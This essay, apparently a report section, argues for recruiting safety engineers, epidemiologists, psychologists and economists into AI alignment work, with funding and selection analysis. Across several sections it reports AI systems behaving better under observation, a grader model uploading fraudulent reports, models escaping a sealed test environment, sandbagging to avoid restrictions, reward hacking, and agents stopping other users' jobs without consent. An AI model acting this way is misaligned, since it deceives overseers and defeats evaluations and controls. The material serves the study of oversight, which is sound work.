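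*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system, including whether to make reporting compulsory, whether to let reporters stay anonymous and whether to count events that caused no harm. METR received two of its incidents anonymously from companies, but it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

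Epidemiologists could therefore improve the definitions and the estimates, but they would need access to the data, so the case for recruiting them is strongest at AI companies and at organisations like METR that can negotiate access.

### Hazards that react to measurement

AI models may behave differently when observed, unlike a corroded valve under inspection or the cholera that John Snow studied by counting deaths. Anthropic warns that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. When researchers interrupted replays of Mythos 5's run to ask about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when they described the question as a private note. Measurement can also affect training, because a model rewarded whenever a monitor finds nothing wrong may learn to evade the monitor. A model used to do the measuring may misbehave too. In OpenAI's case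 of 6 October, a model the company used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

An engineer can list the main ways a relay fails, but nobody can do this for a large neural network, because it has no known design in the engineer's sense. Any probability in a fault tree for the model's own behaviour is therefore uncertain, and may not apply to the next model. For example, in one simulation Mythos 5 acted harmfully in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%.

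This objection is stronger against fault trees than against STPA, which engineers developed for systems that include people, who also misread situations and work around rules. Epidemiologists are used to hazards that adapt, such as bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. But bacteria don't recognise when they are being tested, so epidemiologists' experience answers only part of the objection.

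A better reply is to choose evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), Korbak and colleagues outline an argument that an AI agent working inside a company will not steal its data. A team of testers builds models that try to steal data and checks whether the safeguards stop them, so the argument doesn't assume that the agent is trustworthy. It still requires the testers' models to be at least as good at stealing data as the real agent. A closed network doesn't depend on the model's good intentions either, and Anthropic believes one would have prevented its incidents. But in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, so engineers need to repeat the analysis for each more capable model.

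## Behavioural science, economics and theory in alignment research

Psychologists, economists and complexity theorists have methods for problems that alignment researchers find hard. Psychologists study subjects who often notice when they are being tested, a problem safety engineers rarely face. Economists study people who hide what they know when revealing it would hurt them. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are to solve and to check, ask what a weak checker can learn from a powerful adviser who may be lying. These methods were developed for people or idealised computers, though, and may not work on AI models.

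### The call for social scientists

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the field needed people who could run careful experiments on human judgement. Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of the systems' answers. If the raters make predictable mistakes, a system can learn to exploit those mistakes.

Irving and Askell's main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a human judge and developers train both to win. The hope is that the best way to win is to tell the truth, because an honest opponent can expose a lie. Irving and Askell suspected that this would work only with judges above some level of ability, and that the systems would learn to exploit the biases of weaker judges.

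AI systems could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using human debaters. In one informal trial on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who was present for the debate believed the dishonest debater. The layperson had misunderstood the question and the honest debater never noticed, a flaw that could be found without any knowledge of machine learning.

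In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's announcement of their paper, Irving and Askell invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs. According to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's later experiments with people found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with well-hidden flaws. In 2020 researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity, but some later experiments left it out.

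The call seems to have had less effect on how companies build AI. In a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues judge that cognitive science has so far had a limited role there. Irving, now chief scientist at UK AISI, has since renewed the call with Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues in *AI alignment is a human problem*, which lists five weaknesses in human supervision, including limited attention and the difficulty of checking expert work. Most of these writers want more cognitive science, so they are not neutral judges of the shortage. In one sign of change, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, who study how AI can help human raters, report that they have widened their team's range of disciplines.

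### What the debate experiments found

AI models can now argue in ordinary language, so researchers can test debate with AI debaters and human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after advice from a single AI model.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve after advice from a single model.

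These results are less impressive than they look. Carro's judges chose between two statements, so guessing would have given 50%. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges, and 53 is too few to show that the final score beat guessing. The single adviser also had to defend each statement in turn, so it argued for the wrong one in half the sessions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this kind of comparison can make a single adviser look weaker than it is.

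Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Developers would like to replace human judges with AI because people are slow and expensive. If debate helps people more reliably than it helps AI judges, developers will still need researchers who understand human judgement.

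### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. One explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the problem to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do the same.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and catching 27 would cost at least

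(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to trade safety against cost. A team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model, generally chose less safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's.

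The researchers then checked whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how much other arrangements improved on the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of that improvement remained after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Extra cases after allowing for the three behaviours |
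|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. A safety lead, a programmer with authority to change any part of the system, helped mostly by restoring those behaviours. The safety document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The idea from psychology pointed to a better remedy than more review, which engineers might well have tried first.

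It is less clear that the field needed a psychologist to find this explanation. The original experiments were published decades ago, and any machine-learning researcher can read them. The explanation also fitted less well in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. In that task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic.

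### Does a test measure what it claims to?

Psychologists who design tests call a test consistent if repeating it gives much the same score, and valid if the score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Repeated testing will keep showing misbehaviour 2% of the time, so the tests are consistent, but they aren't a valid measure of how the model behaves in real use.

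One way to check validity is to see whether two tests meant to measure the same quality give similar results. Srinivasan's two software tasks gave conflicting ones. Of the five models, Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task but the smallest, 3 points, on the recommender task. If both tasks measured how safely a model works in a team, they should have ranked the models in a similar order, so neither result is a good guide to how the model would do in a team on a third task.

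Human or automated raters can also make a measurement less valid. Srinivasan and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts and label the agents' behaviour, and told it beforehand how each run had turned out. Psychologists usually keep such information from raters, because someone who knows that a patient died may judge the earlier care more harshly. The model had to support each label with a quotation, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

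Human ratings have similar problems. Voudouris and colleagues note that people's preference between two options can change when someone adds an irrelevant third. A model trained on such ratings may therefore learn the effects of which options people were shown, as well as what they value.

Benchmark design is probably the best case for recruiting behavioural scientists. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to turn abstract ideas about alignment into measurable tasks, and psychologists have long had to do this for ideas such as intelligence and anxiety. Spotting what is wrong with a particular test takes more practice than learning the definitions, which are easy to pick up from a book.

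The main argument against using human psychological tests on AI is that they rely on assumptions that may not hold for it. A psychologist can usually assume that a person's anxiety score today helps predict their anxiety next month. But a developer can retrain a model next week, and a small change in the prompt may alter its behaviour, so a test may need to be validated again for each model and use.

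### A spending cap for an AI agent

In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more and wants something slightly different. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead people with private information to act as the rule-maker wants. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them.

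UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project to apply these tools to AI, led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. They plan to study how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time, and what developers could gain by making it forget.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses limits on what an agent may do. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend money on each job. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to spend $200 more, and the company can only cap how much it spends.

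The best cap is $800. On jobs that need less than $600, the agent still overspends by $200. On jobs that need between $600 and $1,000, it spends exactly $800, which is the average need for those jobs. On a scale from 0 to 1, with b for the agent's bias,

best cap = 1 − b

If the harm from an error grows with its square, this cap reduces the average harm by about 27%.

Now suppose the company tests an agent's ability before setting its cap. A weak agent can't fake a pass, but a capable one can fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If weak agents overspend by $300 and capable ones by $100, the company can set a cap of $700 for agents that fail and $900 for agents that pass, so sandbagging would only get a capable agent a tighter cap.

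If the biases are the other way round, the company would like to give capable agents the tighter cap of $700. But then a capable agent would deliberately fail the test to get the $900 cap. The company's best option is to ignore the test when setting caps and give every agent the same one, about $776 if the two kinds are equally common and both can spend that much.

AI companies may be close to this second case, because their safety policies require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on purpose when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Alignment researchers already knew about this behaviour, called sandbagging. The economists worked out when a rule rewards sandbagging and what the best rule is in that case, which would be hard to do after only a short course in economics.

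The model also assumes that the company knows how bias changes with capability, which alignment researchers are still trying to find out, and that the agent has stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that "preferences" may be just a convenient way to describe consistent behaviour, but in that case the results apply only to AI models that behave consistently.

### When agents work for different people

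Economists also study how people with different aims share a limited resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate AI agent with using a single agent for everyone.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a single agent. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% for teams and 32% for a single agent.

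Some agents behaved selfishly, in line with the usual worry that everyone takes too much of a shared resource. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. But many agents in the larger teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

With four or eight users, the Claude teams outperformed the single agent once they had a team lead instructed to put the most valuable jobs first. In another setting, where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, three simple instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending the call, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent's rate was 84.3%.

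None of these remedies changed what the agents would gain or lose, so the study gives only modest support for recruiting economists. Much of the trouble looks more like the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues described. These scenarios mostly left room for compromise, so incentives may matter more when users' aims conflict sharply.

### What theorists added to debate

Complexity theorists supplied the main argument that debate could let a weak judge supervise a stronger system. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a picture of about a million pixels shows a cat or a dog, and the judge may look at only one pixel. The honest debater can make the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. If each round halves the disputed area, about 20 rounds reduce it to a single pixel (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000), which the judge can check.

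This works only if the honest debater can tell which half contains the false claim. In OpenAI's experiments, people sometimes gave long arguments whose flaw neither side could find. Theorists responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that this method avoids the problem under certain conditions. According to UK AISI's agenda, nobody had yet tested it in practice.

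Some of the proofs also idealise the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgements as correct by definition, whereas people make mistakes when checking. If a procedure needs ten human judgements and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, at least one will be wrong about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Theorists can allow for such errors, but they need experimenters to measure them.

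Researchers have also begun to use debate in training. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI model's feedback. In another experiment, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

Philosophers helped to define what a debate should aim for when there is no known correct answer to check against. Irving and Askell borrowed the idea of reflective equilibrium, which they describe as the answer people would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and no biases, though they doubted that this is well defined for real people. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent framework to examine whether a system is aligned enough,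 for whom and with what trade-offs. Such work can reveal a bad target, but it is difficult to test and seldom specifies what a developer should build.

Physicists have mostly worked on how models learn. Developers can't predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method, based on the conservation of energy, that reaches solutions with known probabilities. UK AISI hopes this will make it easier to steer models toward safer behaviour, but the project hasn't yet shown that it does.

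### Which groups are already well supplied?

In its announcement, UK AISI lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funds, but gives no figures for each. The earlier counts of conference papers and staff suggest that few people from any of these fields work on alignment, though a small number can sometimes be enough.

Debate research seems to have more theorists than experimenters. Carro and colleagues describe much of the work since 2018 as theoretical, and a promising protocol had still not been tested with people. Another experimental psychologist would probably contribute more to this problem than another complexity theorist.

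AI may also reduce the need for people who can prove theorems. Paliskara and colleagues mention that OpenAI used many agents to obtain a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Theorists may still be needed to decide what is worth proving. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Edmund Lau's write-up of a talk by Irving, argues that alignment researchers should state their problems clearly and in the language of other disciplines.

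### How to tell a working import from a borrowed word

Cyberneticians applied feedback to whole societies without settling what error to measure, and alignment researchers could make a similar mistake. In his talk, Irving defended using simplified models, as physicists do, as long as someone checks whether the lessons hold in real systems.

Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention, shows that a majority of fairly good judges is more accurate than one judge if their errors are independent. Three such judges who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

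AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models scored 89.61%, 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges amounted to about two independent votes. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, so developers can't use it to justify a panel of similar models.

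An economic result about pay has a comparable weakness. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll showed that when an employer doesn't know what a worker can do, the safest contract pays a fixed share of the output. As UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out, the proof assumes the worker can't do severe harm, but severe harm is the main concern with a powerful AI agent. A worker who gets 10% of any profit and bears none of the losses earns the same from wrecking the company as from producing nothing.

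An assumption sometimes fits AI better than it fits people. One of Bergemann's mechanisms, in which agents report on one another, requires very large rewards. An employer could not afford them, but a developer can give a model any number of reward points at no cost.

The same word can also mean different things in different papers, so results about one meaning may not apply to another. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" for how certain a designer is about an AI system's bias, while most alignment researchers use it for the study of a model's internal computations. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a theoretical paper that, like theirs, concerns diffusion of responsibility, but defines it as an outcome that several agents could each have prevented.

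A useful concept from another field should also suggest something to try, as diffusion of responsibility suggested having a safety lead. Where AI agents differ from people, the remedy may have to differ too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine chose the larger service, they would complete only six of the eight possible jobs. Groups did better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one. Human groups seldom need this kind of help because no two members think exactly alike.

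## How to recruit from other disciplines

An economist or accident investigator who could help with alignment research usually has a job, colleagues and a reputation in another field. A funder can pay that person to work on alignment from their own department, bring them to a mentor for a few months, support them through a complete change of field, or place them inside an AI company.

### Grants to people who keep their jobs

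The UK's AI Security Institute launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, partly to attract researchers from other disciplines. The call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed people who were only beginning to explore alignment. The institute's *Our priority research areas* divided the problem into questions for each discipline, so that economists, for example, could easily find theirs. The organisers also said they had deliberately chosen areas that AI safety researchers underrate.

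UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Most of the selection happened at the first stage, since at most one application in eight reached the shortlist, but about three in five of those shortlisted won a grant. According to the timetable in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applications opened on 30 July and closed on 10 September, and applicants would get their first results on 17 September. Newcomers therefore had six weeks and one webinar to learn what alignment researchers needed, and the assessors had a week to read the proposals. Quick reading probably favours applicants who already know the field's vocabulary. UK AISI's staff helped applicants improve their plans and budgets, but only after shortlisting them.

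The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports total funding of more than £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, with individual grants from £50,000 to £1 million. Grantees can also get computing time and advice from an alignment researcher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, a similar average. Smaller awards reach fewer kinds of people. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, which are little use to a psychologist who needs a salary or money to pay human subjects.

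Seven pieces of work funded by the Alignment Project give a rough idea of which disciplines won:

| Subject | Funded work |
|---|---|
| Machine learning | An AI system designed to be safe, at the non-profit LawZero; research on whether models know they are being tested; tests of an extra stage of training meant to align models |
| Economics | Rules that give AI agents reasons to be honest |
| Physics | A more predictable method of training |
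| Cryptography | How little work a verifier can do |
| Game theory and formal proof | Collusion between AI agents that can inspect each other |

Three of the seven projects are in machine learning. The seven are not a random sample, because they are projects that UK AISI chose to publicise or whose researchers published quickly. Even if they were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 80%. At least one grant went to people who already worked on AI safety, so it didn't bring in a new discipline, though it may still be money well spent. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reports that this grant pays five researchers for two years under three group leaders, all of whom were already studying the safety of AI systems.

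The economists were among the first to publish. In September 2026 Bergemann and colleagues described, among other results, a scheme in which a weak and possibly biased AI monitor would choose rewards that lead a stronger AI to do what a human wants. The proof is about idealised agents, and the economists hope that experiments will follow. A paper from November shows a possible weakness of this kind of grant. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Christ, Korten and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard way of checking one piece of a large file against a short fingerprint. One of the researchers has several funders, including the Alignment Project. The question of how little work a verifier needs to do has some bearing on how people might supervise a stronger AI, but cryptographers might well have answered it without any money for alignment. People who stay in their own departments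 also keep their old colleagues and journals, which reward them for work that their discipline values.

The grants also went to fewer countries than the applications came from. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports that the 60 projects came from eight countries. The February 2026 announcement also promised a second round in the summer. The UK AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Such changes are harder on outsiders, because established alignment researchers have other funders to try, while a cognitive scientist who spent the spring preparing a proposal would have no obvious place to send it.

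### Fellowships with a mentor

A fellowship costs much less per person. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week for computing. That comes to $39,000, not counting housing, meals, staff and the mentor's time. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and more than 80% get it. MATS reports that 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of former fellows now work in the field. Many of them had already decided to work on AI safety when they applied, so the 75% overstates the programme's effect.

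The stipend is equivalent to $65,000 a year. That may attract a recent graduate, but an experienced safety engineer would probably have to take a large pay cut and leave home for three months. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a guide for people outside the usual hiring routes, notes that most programmes do not require a doctorate or publications in machine learning, but that application periods are short and many winter programmes had closed by October. People who don't follow the field's news will easily miss the deadlines.

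A fellowship also depends on having suitable mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS asked 12 advisers experienced in AI safety to rate 87 prospective mentors. It generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and the mentors then chose the fellows. This "chain of trust", as MATS calls it, lets a small staff make sensible decisions about research they don't know well. But it also means that an accident investigator can become a fellow only if existing researchers approve a mentor who could use an investigator's expertise. MATS recognised part of this problem and accepted some mentors rated between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly to offset its advisers' biases.

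One remedy is to give each fellow two mentors, one from alignment and one from the fellow's own discipline. Another is to let fellows choose how far to move from their earlier work. At GovAI, a research organisation that studies how governments and companies should manage AI, some fellows took up entirely new subjects while others extended what they had done before (*UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026).

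### How selection can filter out outsiders

MATS (2026), an analysis of five cohorts of applicants, describes how the fellowship chooses people. Nobody has signed it, and MATS's main web page doesn't mention it, so its figures may not be official. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. Roughly 600 advanced to the stage at which mentors chose among them, and about 120 received offers. For experimental research, the programme ranked applicants by

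score = 0.50 × research skill + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding these up, it multiplied each applicant's research skill mark by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. If two applicants both have a research skill mark of 8, that mark adds 4.0 points to the total score of the one with direct experience and 2.4 to that of the one with distant experience. To make up the 1.6-point difference, the second applicant would need about 4.6 more points for technical execution (1.6 / 0.35), and half of the technical execution mark is for machine-learning engineering, where outsiders are likely to be weakest.

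Some discount is reasonable, given the pivot penalty. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* tested whether these multipliers were the right size and found almost nothing to gain from changing them. But the test measured only how well the score predicted which applicants a mentor would rank. When an applicant whom a mentor had ranked was compared with one whom no mentor had ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 67% of the time. If mentors undervalue distant experience, a score that also undervalues it will look accurate. The test also used 480 applicants who had reached the final stage, so it left out the outsiders whom the multipliers had eliminated.

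Mentors' later ratings of fellows would be a better but still flawed test. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in three earlier cohorts. Even these figures may be too high, because each analysis covered only 55 to 67 fellows. Small differences in application scores are therefore a poor guide to how someone will perform. The ratings combine four qualities, and two of them, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission, favour people who are already in the field. The type of reference that best predicted selection, one from an AI safety organisation, also favours them, since an engineer with excellent references from an airline would not have one.

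A programme could test whether its filter is too strict by reserving 12 of the 120 places in each cohort for strong applicants whom the multiplier would otherwise exclude. External reviewers could then judge all the fellows' research without knowing who held the reserved places. Suppose half of ordinary fellows produce useful work, but only 30% of those in reserved places do. The programme would need about 50 fellows in reserved places, or four to five cohorts, to have a good chance of detecting that difference. A single cohort would show almost nothing, so the programme should not abandon the trial after a few early disappointments.

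### Paying for a change of field

Established scientists rarely apply for a student-like fellowship, but some will move if a funder supports them. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowships pair researchers with mentors in a new field. Eight fellows spoke at the foundation's annual meeting in April 2026, and several had brought a method from their old field. Alan Dorsey, a physicist who had studied solids, described waves in the air and sea near the equator with mathematics similar to that used for solids. Saket Navlakha treated the immune system as a machine-learning problem, in which maturing immune cells see only some of the body's protein fragments but must learn to spare the rest. In his model, showing cells 5 to 15% of these fragments could reduce the damage from immune attacks on the body by almost 90%.

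These projects fit the earlier evidence that outsiders do best when they keep a method and change the problem, but talks at a funder's own meeting don't show how many fellows stay in their new field. The US National Institutes of Health's K25 awards similarly help quantitative scientists move into medical research, and the PIBBSS fellowship brings people who study brains, societies and other complex systems into AI safety. Before copying any of these three programmes, a funder should ask how many former fellows were still working in the new field after five years, and how many applicants who narrowly missed an award had moved anyway.

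The main cost of a fellowship is a senior salary. If a year's support costs $200,000 and half the fellows return to their old subjects, each lasting recruit costs $400,000. This is worth paying only if the new work is full-time. Bergemann and Morris have contributed to alignment while remaining economists, so a grant suited them better. A psychologist who will run a laboratory's studies of human raters for the next ten years may need to change fields completely.

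### Specialists inside AI companies

Safety engineers and epidemiologists need records of tests and accidents, much as wartime scientists needed combat reports, and companies hold most of those records. A few programs already recruit experienced people. According to cleverhack's guide, the Anthropic Residency pays experienced technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months, and a fellowship called M3 pays senior security professionals. Universities and companies can also share researchers. For example, Andrew Koh, who wrote the economics paper with Bergemann and Morris, is affiliated with both Columbia University and Google DeepMind.

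AI safety experts have sometimes recognised a shortage of people from outside machine learning. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) asked 54 of them which groups the field should try harder to recruit, and 19 replied. Information security experts came first, ahead of academics and promising doctoral students in machine learning. The sample was small and consisted of people CEA's staff already knew. The need for security may also have been easy to see, because an AI company notices when someone tries to steal its models but may not notice that it lacks a hazard analysis until after an accident.

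Besides a salary, a placement requires the company's time to supervise the specialist and decide what they may see. Six weeks should be long enough to examine one set of tests, but not to find out whether the resulting changes work. The greatest risk is that the specialist can't see the data they need, or that nobody will act on their findings. A specialist who hopes for a permanent job may also avoid criticising the company. An outside funder can reduce these risks by paying the salary and agreeing with the company beforehand which records the specialist will see, who must respond to the recommendations, and what the specialist may publish.

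### What AI research tools change

AI models can now write most of the code for many experiments, which weakens one argument against recruiting outsiders. Suppose a study of how people judge AI answers takes a machine-learning researcher 60 hours to design and 100 hours to program, while a psychologist needs 20 hours to design it and 300 to program it. The machine-learning researcher finishes in 160 hours and the psychologist in 320. If AI cuts the programming time by 90% for both, the psychologist becomes faster, at 50 hours against 70. But if the psychologist also needs 30 hours to check code that the machine-learning researcher can check almost at once, the psychologist takes 80 hours and is slower again.

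Papers from the Alignment Project show how some grantees divide work between people and AI. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), AI tools wrote code, carried out methods and helped put proofs into a form a computer can check, while people chose the hypotheses and interpreted the results. Christ and colleagues first proved a weaker version of their main result without AI. They then worked out which missing step would be enough to prove the full version, which took expertise in cryptography, and asked an OpenAI model to prove that step.

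AI can also supply some of the ideas. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used it, under supervision, to think up experiments as well as run them. A model can explain a famous psychology finding about as easily as it can write a program, so a recruit who offers only textbook knowledge of another discipline has also become less valuable. It is harder to replace practical judgement, such as recognising that a test measures the wrong thing or that an accident report leaves out the critical hour.

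Coding tests may already be a poor way to choose fellows. According to the unsigned MATS analysis, scores on a coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, perhaps partly because few low scorers were admitted and the fellows' scores therefore varied little. Scores for research skill and mathematics helped predict which finalists mentors would rank, but scores for machine-learning engineering didn't. An employer could replace the timed coding test with a small experiment that candidates run with AI tools. The employer would plant a mistake in the AI's work, such as a control group that differs from the test group in two ways, and see who finds it. Candidates from any discipline could take this test, and it would still screen out people who can't tell whether an experiment has worked.

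### A recruitment portfolio

No single method suits every discipline, so a funder should use several and decide in advance what would count as failure. The table shows how a hypothetical £10 million might be divided among them, though the shares are a judgement. Placements get a larger share because safety engineers and epidemiologists can do little without the data that placements provide. Fellowships get less because the field already trains many junior researchers.

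| Method | Budget | Best suited to | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements in AI companies and independent testing organisations | £3.5 million | Safety engineers, epidemiologists, security specialists | After a year, the host has withheld the data or has not changed any test, safeguard or definition |
| Grants to people in their own departments | £3.5 million | Economists, theorists, experimental psychologists | After two years, no alignment researcher has used or tested the results |
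| Fellowships with two mentors and reserved places | £1.5 million | Recent graduates and doctoral students from distant fields | After five cohorts, outside judges rate the outsiders' research clearly below the rest |
| Paid changes of field | £1 million | Experienced researchers who will lead new groups | After three years, fewer than half still work on alignment |
| Tracking what happens to everyone, including rejected applicants | £0.5 million | All of the above | Too few rejected applicants reply to allow a comparison |

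The grants would pay for about eight projects at the Alignment Project's average grant size. If a year-long placement costs £250,000, there would be 14 placements. The rest would support 25 fellows at £60,000 each and five established researchers changing fields at £200,000 each.

Comparing funded applicants with unfunded ones, as in the last row, is cheap but easy to forget. For the Alignment Project, the natural comparison group is the applicants behind the 41 proposals it shortlisted but did not fund. Suppose that two years later, 45 of the 60 funded teams and 10 of the 41 unfunded ones are working on alignment. At the unfunded teams' rate, about 15 of the 60 would probably have been doing so without grants. The £27 million would then have added about 30 teams, at roughly £890,000 each. The true cost per added team would probably be higher, because assessors tend to choose the applicants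 who are most likely to continue in any case.

A funder should not judge the portfolio by how many disciplines it has recruited, because that number can rise while nobody uses the newcomers' work. It also should not judge by citations in the first few years, because papers that combine distant subjects tend to be cited late. If a method fails, the funder should find out why before moving the money. If epidemiologists achieve nothing because a company withholds its records, the funder should negotiate access or place them elsewhere, since recruiting better ones will not help. If they have the records and still find nothing that the company's own staff had missed, the funder should stop recruiting epidemiologists.
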